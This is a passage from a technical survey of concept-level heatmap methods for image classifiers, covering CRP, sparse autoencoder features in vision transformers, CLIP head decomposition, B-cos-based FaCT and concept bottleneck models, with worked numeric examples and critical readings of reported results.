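Every rule did better than ranking units by their average output, so relevance is informative whichever rule is used. But no rule was best for all four models. Dreyer and colleagues recommend the $\gamma$ rule as a compromise between faithfulness and steadiness.

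This answers only part of the objection, because the test checks whether LRP ranks the units correctly, and a rule that does this well could still mark the wrong pixels. Anyone drawing a CRP map should therefore state which rule they used and compare it with at least one other. A region that appears under only one rule needs a separate test, such as covering it and measuring the concept score again.

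### Units that mix several concepts

CRP can separate concepts only if the network keeps them in separate units. If the network in the worked example computed $A+2B$ in a single unit, CRP could produce only the undivided map (2, 6, 6).

The watermark unit is a real example of this. It responded to letters on photographs of safes and mops, but the network also used it legitimately, to recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. "Thin white lines" might be a better name for it than "watermark". Achtibat and colleagues warn that removing such a unit could make the network worse at recognising other classes, and suggest correcting only the classes affected by the watermark.

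A concept can also be spread over several units. Achtibat and colleagues accept that this is generally the case, and they group units that respond to similar images. One can then pass relevance through the whole group to get a combined map. But the four button units would have ended up in one group, and their combined map would have hidden that some supported "remote control" and others opposed it.

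A more general solution passes relevance through a concept vector instead of a single unit. It rewrites the feature vector as a sum of concept vectors plus a residual, divides the relevance among these parts, and continues the backward pass from the chosen part. Dreyer and colleagues say that CRP extends to such directions in principle, and Chormai and colleagues had traced the components of IBD in a similar way. The map no longer depends on single units, but it is only as specific as the concept vector. If the "sofa" vector also responds to walls, a correct map of its contribution will include the wall.

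## Making concept heatmaps for vision transformers

A vision transformer can move evidence from one corner of the image to the opposite corner in a single layer, while a convolutional filter moves it only a few grid locations at a time. An enlarged map of a concept's responses can therefore highlight regions even further from the evidence than it would in a convolutional network.

### How evidence moves between tokens

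A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector called a token. At first, a token contains only the content and position of its own patch. The model also has a class token, which belongs to no patch. Many models compute their output from the class token's final value.

In each layer, self-attention adds information from all tokens to every token. Several attention heads do this in parallel. For token $q$, head $h$ computes a weight $\alpha^h_{qi}$ for every token $i$, and the layer adds the following sum to token $q$:

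$$\sum_h\sum_i \alpha^h_{qi}\,W^h z_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha^h_{qi}=1 .$$

Here $z_i$ is token $i$ and $W^h$ is a learned matrix. A small network, the MLP, then processes each token separately.

Suppose an image has only three patches, showing a wall, a sofa and a lamp. One head turns the sofa's pattern into a value of 4 along some new direction, while the other two patches have a value of 0. The attention weights could be these:

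| Receiving token | Weight on wall | Weight on sofa | Weight on lamp | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Sofa | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Lamp | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A detector for this direction responds most strongly at the wall token, although the wall contributed nothing to the value. Ordinary training doesn't penalize this, because the class token can collect the information from any token.

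### Sparse autoencoders and the usual maps

To find concepts in tokens, researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each token $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+b .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one SAE feature. Training chooses the matrices and the constant vector $b$ to minimise

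$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Another version, the TopK SAE, keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

Each feature has two vectors. A row of $W_e$ detects the feature, and a column of $W_d$ gives what the feature adds to the token. The earlier sofa and lamplight example showed why we may need both. No feature's map shows the residual $h-\hat h$. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) accepted SAEs that left up to 15% of the tokens' variance unexplained.

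In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on a CLIP model with 14 by 14 patches, expanding each token from 768 numbers to 49,152 features. To find out what a feature represents, they looked at the images with the highest average activation. They then made a presence map by using the feature's activations in a single image as a soft mask, so that patches with a high activation stayed bright. The map for a "hen" feature highlighted the bird, and other features responded to nets or to the printed word "milk".

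The practice is still common. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies transformers that generate images, uses the patch around a feature's most active token as visual evidence for that feature, and collects 64 such patches per feature.

It works best in early layers, where tokens have exchanged little information. The residual replacement study describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that responded only if the corner fitted within one patch. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand across three models and found that features in later layers used more of the surrounding image. In every layer, 16 people without experience in this field found features easier to interpret than single units, without knowing which were which. But even when a feature is easy to name from its brightest patches, the evidence for it may be elsewhere in the image.

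### Comparing active patches with the evidence

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) tested whether the patches where a feature is most active are also the ones that activate it. They trained an SAE for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model with 14-pixel patches, on 500 million patches from ImageNet.

Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), explains a feature's activation $z_k$ at a token by tracing it back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input patches. The resulting map is the feature's effective receptive field. It shows how much each patch influenced the feature in this image, which an ordinary receptive field does not.

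Tracing through self-attention is harder than tracing through a filter because the attention weights also depend on the image. In the example, the wall token received 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If we treat the weight as fixed, the whole 3.2 goes to the sofa. But the model computed the 0.8 from the tokens, so some of the relevance should go to the weight too. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 3.2 to the weight and 3.2 to the value, which together are twice the amount to be explained. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for attention layers, divides the relevance between the two so that the total stays the same.

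Han and colleagues compared AttnLRP with integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They ran an insertion test for each method, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returned as they added patches to a blank image. They also ran the test with patches ordered by the feature's own activation, the order the usual map implies.

Ranking by attribution restored the activation faster than ranking by activation across the layers, and AttnLRP did best. The gain was modest for features whose active patches already matched their evidence. Plain gradients may have done worse because they are noisy in vision transformers. In the residual replacement study, correcting for this noise raised the faithfulness of small networks of SAE features in CLIP from 52.2% to 82.3%.

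One feature, which the researchers named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but its effective receptive field highlighted spilled pills. Someone who saw only the most active patch might have called the feature a floor detector or given up on naming it.

To estimate how common such displaced features are, the researchers inspected the first 100 features of every layer by hand. They counted a feature as displaced if its most active patches didn't match its effective receptive field. Displaced features were rare before layer 9, and those few were active only at the class token. The share of displaced features peaked at about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the network.

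If the first 100 features were a random sample, finding 14 displaced ones would be compatible with a true share of roughly 9% to 22%. But they may not be representative, because the SAEs were of the Matryoshka type, which learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The first features usually belong to the smallest dictionary, where concepts tend to be broad. The count also assumes that the attribution is right, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling was subjective. The usual map still seems adequate for most features, but risky in late layers, where the most recognisable concepts are.

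### What insertion tests show about causes

In May 2026, the same researchers extended this work in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). They now call the map an instance-specific effective receptive field, to stress that it applies to only one image. They also renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation, replacing "causal" with "concept-anchored". The calculation for SAE features is essentially the same.

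The new examples show that the maps can help explain features whose activation locations are uninformative. One feature in layer 22 was active at seemingly arbitrary places. Its effective receptive fields marked three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the researchers named it "Three". A feature of the class token has no brightest patch, because that token has no location in the image. Attribution showed that one such feature drew on green areas across the whole image.

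In the insertion tests, attribution generally did better than activation ranking. AttnLRP again did best, and integrated gradients came close. The paper also gives fidelity scores for class heatmaps of convolutional networks, drawn with another method called sharing ratio decomposition. These scores don't measure how well the maps explain SAE features in a transformer. Fidelity here is the correlation between the importance of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in the class score after removing them. Sharing ratio decomposition's best scores were 0.206 for VGG16 and 0.142 for ResNet50, compared with 0.199 and 0.135 for the best alternative.

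Kim and colleagues describe the insertion test as a proxy for whether the marked patches are sufficient, and they don't claim formal causal identification. Their more limited claim fits the evidence better. Adding patches to a blank image is an experiment, so it shows that those patches can activate the feature when everything else is blank. It doesn't show which patches were necessary to activate the feature in the original photograph.

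According to Han and colleagues, "Despair" is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Compare three imaginary features that all have an activation of 4 when both are visible:

| Visible patches | Needs pills and face | Needs either one | Needs pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pills | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Face | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the test inserts the pills first and then the face, the last two features both give 0, 4 and 4, so we can't tell them apart. The first feature's activation rises only when the face appears, although the pills are just as necessary. Covering the pills and the face one at a time in the original photograph would distinguish all three features. We need to run this test on "despair" before we can say that it requires both the pills and the face.

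The blank background is another limitation. Blank patches are still tokens, and since attention weights must sum to 1, they receive a share of the attention. The inserted patches may therefore activate the feature more or less strongly than they did in the photograph.

Making these maps also requires choosing how to turn the attributions into one value per patch. AttnLRP gives several numbers for each token, and Kim and colleagues combine them by taking the vector's length. If one token has the attributions (1, −1) and another has (0.4, 0.4), their lengths are 1.41 and 0.57, so the first looks more important. Adding the numbers instead gives 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, which reverses the order. Lengths are also never negative, so the map doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the activation, and its values don't add up to the activation. The sum is better for a map that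 has to show contributions.

### Features that are active in the same places

A heatmap can mark the right patches without showing which concept a feature represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) reports pairs of SAE features that were active on almost the same regions but represented different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. Tracing the features back to the pixels may not separate them, because both properties belong to the same pixels.

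Their solution is to change the feature and look at the result. If a token $h_p$ has an activation of $z_{p,k}$ for feature $k$, whose decoder vector is $w_k$, they replace the token with

$$h_p'=h_p+(\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k .$$

A value of $\gamma=2$ doubles the feature, and $\gamma=0$ removes it. A separate network then turns the changed tokens back into an image. In one case, the images that activated a feature most and least suggested that it was related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which supported the pale-feather interpretation.

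To compare kinds of evidence, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that reads images, an explanation of a feature and two new photographs. The model had to choose the photograph in which the feature was more active, so guessing would be right half the time. The test used 1,000 features per dataset, with five pairs of photographs for each. These are the percentages of correct answers for features of DINOv3, an image encoder (NABirds is another collection of bird photographs):

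| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Most active images, with maps | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus images with low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| The same, plus changed images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Images with low activation helped much more than the changed images, and they took almost no effort to add. Someone who presents an SAE feature's heatmap should therefore also show similar photographs in which the feature is inactive.

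The benchmark left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. This probably excluded many displaced features, so the maps may be less helpful for SAE features in general. The edited images aren't fully reliable either, since patch features had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time when the researchers measured them again after an edit.

Gu and colleagues also trace class-token features back to patch features. They take the gradient $g_p$ of the class-token feature's activation with respect to the token at patch $p$, and compute

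$$z_{p,k}\,(g_p\cdot w_k).$$

This product estimates how much patch feature $k$ contributes at that patch. If one starts from a class score instead, it gives an approximate contribution map for an SAE feature.

In one example, the patch feature with the highest total was an "elsewhere" feature, which is active away from an object but signals that the object is present. Its presence map would make it look like a background detector, even though activation away from an object can be part of how the model represents that object.

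### Splitting CLIP's output into heads and patches

With CLIP, one can also split the output into parts and describe them with text, without training an SAE. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "An image of a sofa" and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, made use of the fact that each layer adds its result to the class token. The image vector is therefore a sum of everything the layers added, and the attention part is itself a sum over heads and tokens:

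$$M(I)=\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h}+r,\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from token $i$, and the matrix $P$ converts the class token into CLIP's shared space. The remainder $r$ contains the MLPs' contributions and the class token's starting value.

The dot product of each term with a text vector $t$ gives its contribution to the score for that text. Suppose there are only two heads and three patches, and the text is "sofa":

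| | Wall patch | Sofa patch | Lamp patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Head B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Both heads | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

If the remainder contributes 0.4, the score is 3.1. The bottom row is the heatmap for "sofa", which corresponds to a class activation map with the text vector in place of the class weights. Each head's row shows what that head contributes at each patch. If Head A specialised in colour and the text named a class, Head A's row would be a contribution map for colour.

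Gandelsman and colleagues tested the combined heatmaps for localisation accuracy, not faithfulness, by comparing them with the outlines of objects in 4,276 ImageNet images. They first subtracted the average heatmap over all classes to leave what is specific to one class. The maps correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for Grad-CAM and 65.7% for the attention weights alone.

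### Naming the heads

To label an attention head, Gandelsman and colleagues collected its outputs for many images and compared them with 3,498 short descriptions, most written by ChatGPT. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the outputs. It then removes that direction from the outputs and the other descriptions before picking the next one.

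Some heads in a large CLIP model had clear themes. The first descriptions for one head were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", and other heads seemed to specialise in colours, textures or counting. For a head that responded to places, the heatmap for "Photo taken in Paris, France" highlighted the Eiffel Tower.

Other heads represented a mix of concepts. The list for one contained dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls, so calling its heatmap "dogs" would be misleading. According to *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), CLIP has few attention heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to represent several. That paper therefore also splits each head's contribution by unit. The last four layers of the large CLIP model have only 64 heads, whereas Lim and colleagues' SAE had tens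 of thousands of features for a single layer.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the names on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where models often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. They removed the heads that seemed to represent locations by replacing their contributions with averages. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the names clearly helped the researchers choose heads, although part of the gain might have come from removing any heads. With a larger CLIP model, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

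### What the sum leaves out

The sum is exact for a given image. CLIP normalises the class token before the final step, and this normalisation depends on the whole token, so Gandelsman and colleagues calculate its scale and shift for the image, treat them as fixed, and divide the constant part equally among the attention terms. This doesn't change the pattern of the heatmap. But removing a term would change the normalisation, and therefore the other terms.

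The explanations also simplify the sum, because the heatmaps omit the remainder and the descriptions cover only the last four attention layers. To check how much this loses, the researchers replaced the rest of the sum with its average over many images, and kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25% to 72.77%. The descriptions therefore preserve most of what CLIP needs for this task, although this doesn't show that each description is accurate.

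These averages replace only what a layer adds directly to the class token. An early layer can still change the patch tokens that later heads use. Gandelsman and colleagues leave out these indirect effects, so a layer with a small direct contribution may still be important.

Indirect effects matter a great deal for a heatmap. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ shows that a head took something from token $i$, but by the last four layers that token can contain evidence from anywhere in the image. In the table above, Head B took 0.9 from the wall token. If an earlier layer had copied the sofa's pattern into that token, the heatmap would colour the wall even though the sum is correct. Han and colleagues found the largest share of displaced features in these late layers. To find the pixels behind such a contribution, one would have to trace its value back through the earlier layers to the image, as CaFE does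 for SAE features.

The method also depends on the architecture. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the formula doesn't carry over directly to transformers that restrict attention to windows or blocks of the image. For these models, one has to work out the contributions again from the operations the network uses.

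## Using networks whose concept contributions add up exactly

IBD left an average residual of 65.9% because it had to fit its concepts to a network trained without them. A residual can't arise if the network is built so that only concepts contribute to the class score. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds image classifiers in which the class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions.

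### Layers that are linear for each image

FaCT relies on B-cos layers, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, proposed as a replacement for the ordinary layers of a network. An ordinary unit takes the dot product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1 and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

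$$y=(\hat w\cdot x)\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

With weights (0.6, 0.8) and $B=2$, the input (3, 4) gives an output of 5 because it points in the same direction as the weights, making the cosine 1. The input (5, 0) is just as long, but its cosine is 0.6, so the output is only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

For a given input, the cosine factor is simply a number, and one can multiply it into the weights. The layer then acts on that input as a matrix, and the matrices of all $L$ layers combine into one:

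$$f(x)=W_L\cdots W_2\,W_1\,x=W(x)\,x .$$

$W(x)$ changes from image to image. Multiplying the row of $W(x)$ for a class by the pixel values, entry by entry, gives contributions that add up to the class score. Added constants would break this sum, so *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) removes them from every layer, including the normalisation layers. It also stores each colour value together with its complement, so black pixels are no longer all zeros and can contribute, unlike in integrated gradients with a black baseline.

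An ordinary ReLU network without constants is also a linear map for each image. Its exact contributions are the gradient times the input, but heatmaps of these contributions are usually hard to read and do poorly in quantitative tests. B-cos networks differ in how the cosine affects training. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. Training the network to give the correct class a high score therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that are typical of the class.

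Böhle and colleagues tested localisation by arranging photographs from different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph from that class. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation considerably but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

In vision transformers, the pixel contributions don't quite add up to the class score, because these models add a position code to every token and part of the score comes from those codes. FaCT's transformer versions start from the same networks, so their pixel contributions probably don't quite add up either.

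### Putting the concepts inside the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues take a trained B-cos network and insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) after one of its layers. Like the network, the SAE has no constants, so its activations are $z_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a_{ij})$ and its reconstruction is $\hat a_{ij}=W_d\,z_{ij}$.

An SAE usually only describes a network's features, while the network's later layers still use the original feature vectors $a_{ij}$. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the reconstruction $\hat a_{ij}$, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct can't affect the class score. The SAE has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and keeps the 16 to 64 strongest at each location, depending on the network and layer.

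Since the remaining layers are linear for a given image, they give each concept $k$ at each location a weight $g_{ijk}$, and the class score is

$$S_c=\sum_k\Big(\sum_{i,j}g_{ijk}\,z_{ijk}\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the concept's contribution. The layers before the SAE are linear for the image as well, and ReLU only multiplies each number by 1 or 0. A concept's total activation is therefore a sum over the pixels $x_p$ with image-dependent weights $m_{pk}$:

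$$\sum_{i,j}z_{ijk}=\sum_p m_{pk}\cdot x_p .$$

Suppose the concept "wheel" has an activation of 5 at one location and a weight of 1.6, and "window" has an activation of 2 at another location and a weight of 1. Their contributions are 8 and 2, which add up to the class score of 10. If the wheel's pixels supply 4 of the 5 units of activation for "wheel" and the road's pixels supply 1, then 6.4 of the contribution of 8 comes from the wheel and 1.6 from the road.

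When a concept is active at several locations, a map of its contribution can differ from a map of its activation, because the weights $g_{ijk}$ can vary between locations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two maps in their experiments and show the activation. Their heatmaps therefore show which pixels activated a concept, and a separate number gives the concept's contribution to the class.

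For a photograph of a school bus, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the class score. A late-layer "wheel" concept also contributed, and an early-layer "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of the wheel concept's activation. Together, the concepts in either layer account for the whole class score, so adding percentages from different layers would double-count contributions.

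All classes use the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. One network classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and an ordinary heatmap didn't show why. In FaCT, the concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both classes, while one other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball.

ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the unmodified B-cos networks, for two convolutional architectures and a transformer. On CUB, it fell by less than 1%. Adding the SAE increased one network's processing time for 50,000 images from 104 seconds to at most 112. The larger drawback is that FaCT can't explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use. It requires a B-cos version of the classifier, and the explanation applies to that version.

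### What an exact sum leaves open

Suppose a network computes $f=x_1x_2$ with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, so its output is 6. The first three rows below each treat $f$ as a linear map whose weights depend on the input, as a B-cos network does.

| | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions with weights $(x_2,\ 0)$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Contributions with weights $(0,\ x_1)$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
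| Contributions with weights $(x_2/2,\ x_1/2)$ | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drop in the output when the input is set to 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

All three splits are exact for any values, but none of them predicts what happens when we remove an input. Removing either one lowers the output from 6 to 0. No exact split could predict both drops, because they add up to 12 and the contributions have to add up to 6.

The B-cos rule gives one possible split of the output by treating the cosine as fixed. For the unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4), the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the first entry leaves (0, 4), and the output falls from 5 to 2.56, a drop of 2.44. Removing the second leaves (3, 0), and the output falls to 1.08, a drop of 3.92. The contributions are in the same order as the drops but are smaller, because removing an entry also turns the input away from the weights, which lowers the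 cosine.

Still, the exact sum in a B-cos network has advantages over an arbitrary one. It follows from the operations the network performs, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline and path, as with integrated gradients, or a propagation rule, as with LRP. Training also favours weights that resemble the input, which an exact sum alone doesn't guarantee. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) offers some evidence that building models this way improves attribution. It ranked 23 attribution methods with a test based on single deletions. Intrinsically explainable models, which include B-cos networks, did much better than standard ones, although higher scores tended to come with lower accuracy.

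The concepts aren't unique either, because training a second SAE on the same layer gives different concepts whose contributions also add up exactly. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues changed only how many concepts the SAE keeps at each location, the resulting dictionaries had a stability score of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. A concept that contributes 10% in one version may therefore be split in two, or missing, in another.

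### Removing the concepts

Contributions that add up exactly don't determine what removing a concept would do, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured it. They took eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes, deleted concepts in order of their contribution, and recorded the class score and the overall accuracy. Both fell faster than when the concepts were ordered by gradient saliency or by the Sobol indices that CRAFT uses, especially in early layers.

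The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Sobol indices. Estimating them takes many runs with randomly weakened concepts, and with thousands of concepts, the researchers had enough computing power for only 4 sets of runs. CRAFT uses 32 sets for its few concepts per class. Even 4 sets took more than 32,000 runs per image. FaCT gets its contributions without any such runs, which is a practical advantage regardless of how better-estimated indices would have compared.

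In the early layers, deleting just a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image. When the researchers protected them from deletion, the sharp collapse disappeared, but ordering by contribution still worked best. The researchers suspect that the SAE uses these concepts to represent the average feature vector, which it would otherwise store as a constant. If so, removing the constants from the equations moved their influence into concepts, which then receive a share of every class score and a heatmap, although they may carry little information about the particular image. When reading a FaCT explanation, it therefore helps to check how often a concept is active before giving it a meaning.

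### Measuring whether a concept is consistent

A concept is easier to name if its heatmaps mark similar things in different photographs. One could check this by comparing the maps with outlines of annotated parts, but datasets label only some parts. Some of FaCT's concepts, such as a ship's mast, had no label, and others, such as the white blaze on a dog's face, were finer than the labels.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore compare the marked regions using DINOv2, an image encoder whose features are similar for corresponding parts of different objects. They enlarge the DINOv2 feature map with a separate network until it has a feature vector $h_p$ for every pixel. For concept $k$ and image $I$, they average these vectors with the heatmap as weights $A_{k,p}$, which add up to 1:

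$$E_k(I)=\sum_p A_{k,p}(I)\,h_p(I).$$

The consistency of the concept is the similarity of these averages across pairs of images, weighted by how active the concept is in each:

$$\sum_{I\neq J}s_k(I)\,s_k(J)\,\cos\big(E_k(I),E_k(J)\big).$$

The C²-score is the mean consistency of all concepts minus the consistency of a concept with random heatmaps. Without this subtraction, methods that find concepts separately for each class would have an advantage. Random maps have a consistency of about 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because images of the same class look alike.

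In the last block of a ResNet50, the score was 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the B-cos network's single units. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT and CRP. The score seems to match people's judgement, since it correlated positively with the ratings of each of the 38 participants in the user study below, and above 0.7 for 20 of them. This comparison covered only late-layer concepts.

But the C²-score depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity. The transformer feature "Three", which marked very different things from one photograph to the next, would probably score badly, although its meaning is clear to a person. A high score also doesn't show that the network's decision depends on the concept.

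### What people made of the heatmaps

For the user study, the researchers drew 200 FaCT concepts and 60 single units at random, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Participants saw the ten images that activated each concept most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. Each FaCT concept came in two versions, one with heatmaps and one with the images alone. Every participant saw some concepts of each kind but never both versions of the same one, so remembering one version couldn't affect how they rated the other.

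Participants found FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the single units. Heatmaps also raised the ratings, by about half a point on average for early-layer concepts. Ratings rose by 3 points for a concept representing a plain background and by 2.5 for one representing upward curves. Such patterns are hard to guess from whole photographs, which have so many other things in common.

The size of the heatmaps' effect is less certain. The researchers plotted it only for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and concepts picked for a low score tend to score higher with a second group of raters even if the heatmaps don't help. Like the ratings of IBD, these ratings don't measure faithfulness.

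FaCT doesn't name its concepts. The researchers added names with an automatic method that compares activations with CLIP's. For the "limbs" concept, the best of the method's top three suggestions was "flexible".

### Learning a named map from CLIP

Other researchers start with named concepts and train a concept bottleneck model to produce a map for each. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) introduces one such model, SALF-CBM. A language model lists concepts for every class. CLIP then supplies the training targets through the red-circle procedure that language-anchored decomposition later used, here with a 7 by 7 grid on each training image. A single linear layer, applied at every location of an existing network's feature map, learns to reproduce CLIP's values.

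The model averages or otherwise pools each map into one number $c_m$, standardises it with the concept's mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ over the training images, and multiplies it by a class weight:

$$\text{contribution of concept } m=w_{cm}\,\frac{c_m-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}.$$

These contributions and a constant add up to the class score. But the heatmap is the enlarged concept map without the standardisation or the class weight, so it is a presence map. Suppose "fur" has a pooled score of 0.2 in a photograph, where the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, and its weight for "dog" is 2. Fur then contributes −2 to the "dog" score, because the photograph shows less fur than average. The heatmap would still highlight the fur.

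Unlike usual classifier training, this procedure rewards the network for responding to a concept at the right place. But the loss only compares different images at the same location. It never directly compares two locations in the same image, as a viewer does. CLIP also processes the whole image around the circle, and its answer may depend on the surroundings.

The maps reduce accuracy little or not at all. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications. The "sparse" models use only a few concepts or features for each class, which keeps the explanations short.

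| | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, sparse | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| SALF-CBM, sparse | 74.35 | 46.73 | 75.32 |
| Original network, all features | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| SALF-CBM, all concepts | 76.21 | 49.38 | 76.26 |

Preparing the targets takes the most computation. With 49 circles for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, CLIP has to process more than 60 million images, though only once.

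Benou and Riklin Raviv used the same kind of localisation test as Gandelsman and colleagues, with 4,276 outlined ImageNet images. The maps classified 76.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.0% for the best of six ordinary heatmap methods and 71.3% for Grad-CAM. For this test they replaced the concept list with the names of the ImageNet classes, so the result shows how well the method locates whole objects but gives little evidence about its maps for concepts such as "fur" or "wheel".

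Users can also edit a map and recompute the class. In one photograph, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter because most of the concepts it detected in that region were related to signs. Raising the map values for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" there corrected the prediction. The edit shows that the class score depends on these two maps, but not that the maps detect what their names describe. A still photograph can't show the ability to change color, for example.

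### Tying the score to the map with attention

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses concept labels for whole images instead of CLIP's circles. The model also computes concept maps by applying one linear layer at every location. It separately computes the similarity between each concept and a summary of the whole image, and an attention layer combines these similarities with the maps to give the final concept scores. Training rewards correct classes and concepts, and an entropy term favours few concepts at each location.

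The class heatmap is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its class weight. Its values don't have to add up to the class score, even though it looks like a contribution map, because the class score uses the concept scores the attention layer outputs. Part of the evidence can come from the whole-image summary, which has no location on the map.

The researchers tested the model on RIVAL-10, which has ten classes and outlines for 18 attributes such as horns. The table compares it with a post-hoc CBM and with CSS, an earlier model based on CLIP. The maps for both of these models come from Grad-CAM. The last two columns show how well the concept maps fit the outlines. Overlap is the shared area divided by the total area covered by the map and outline together, while precision is the shared area divided by the map's area. Both are multiplied by the classification accuracy, and all values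 are percentages.

| | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Overlap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM (transformer) | 40.0 | 90.2 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| CSS | 85.7 | 98.7 | 17.1 | 39.3 |
| SL-CBM | 90.2 | 99.1 | 16.2 | 44.6 |

SL-CBM's maps are more precise than CSS's, but they miss more of the outlined area. Their overlap is also slightly lower, at 16%, which is poor for a model designed to localise concepts. On CUB, Zhang and colleagues report a concept accuracy of 83.7%, well above the two other models, but a class accuracy of only about 61%. SALF-CBM reached 74% with a network already trained on birds.

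### Concepts for each patch of CLIP

In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) train an SAE with 8,192 concepts on the patch features of a CLIP model. They first smooth these features by replacing each one with a weighted average over the patches that would have similar features in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. A concept's activations at the patches form its map. To classify images, they train a linear layer on the mean and maximum of each map, so the class score depends only on the concept maps.

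With this layer, CFM classified 78.9% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.2% for a linear layer on CLIP's own features. On Places365, CFM reached 55.4% and CLIP's features 55.1%. Only the smoothing layer, the SAE and a new linear layer for each task need training, so CLIP can be used unchanged. The same concepts also work for dividing an image into labelled regions. CFM's average overlap with the correct regions was 41.3%, compared with 41.4% for the smoothed features without an SAE.

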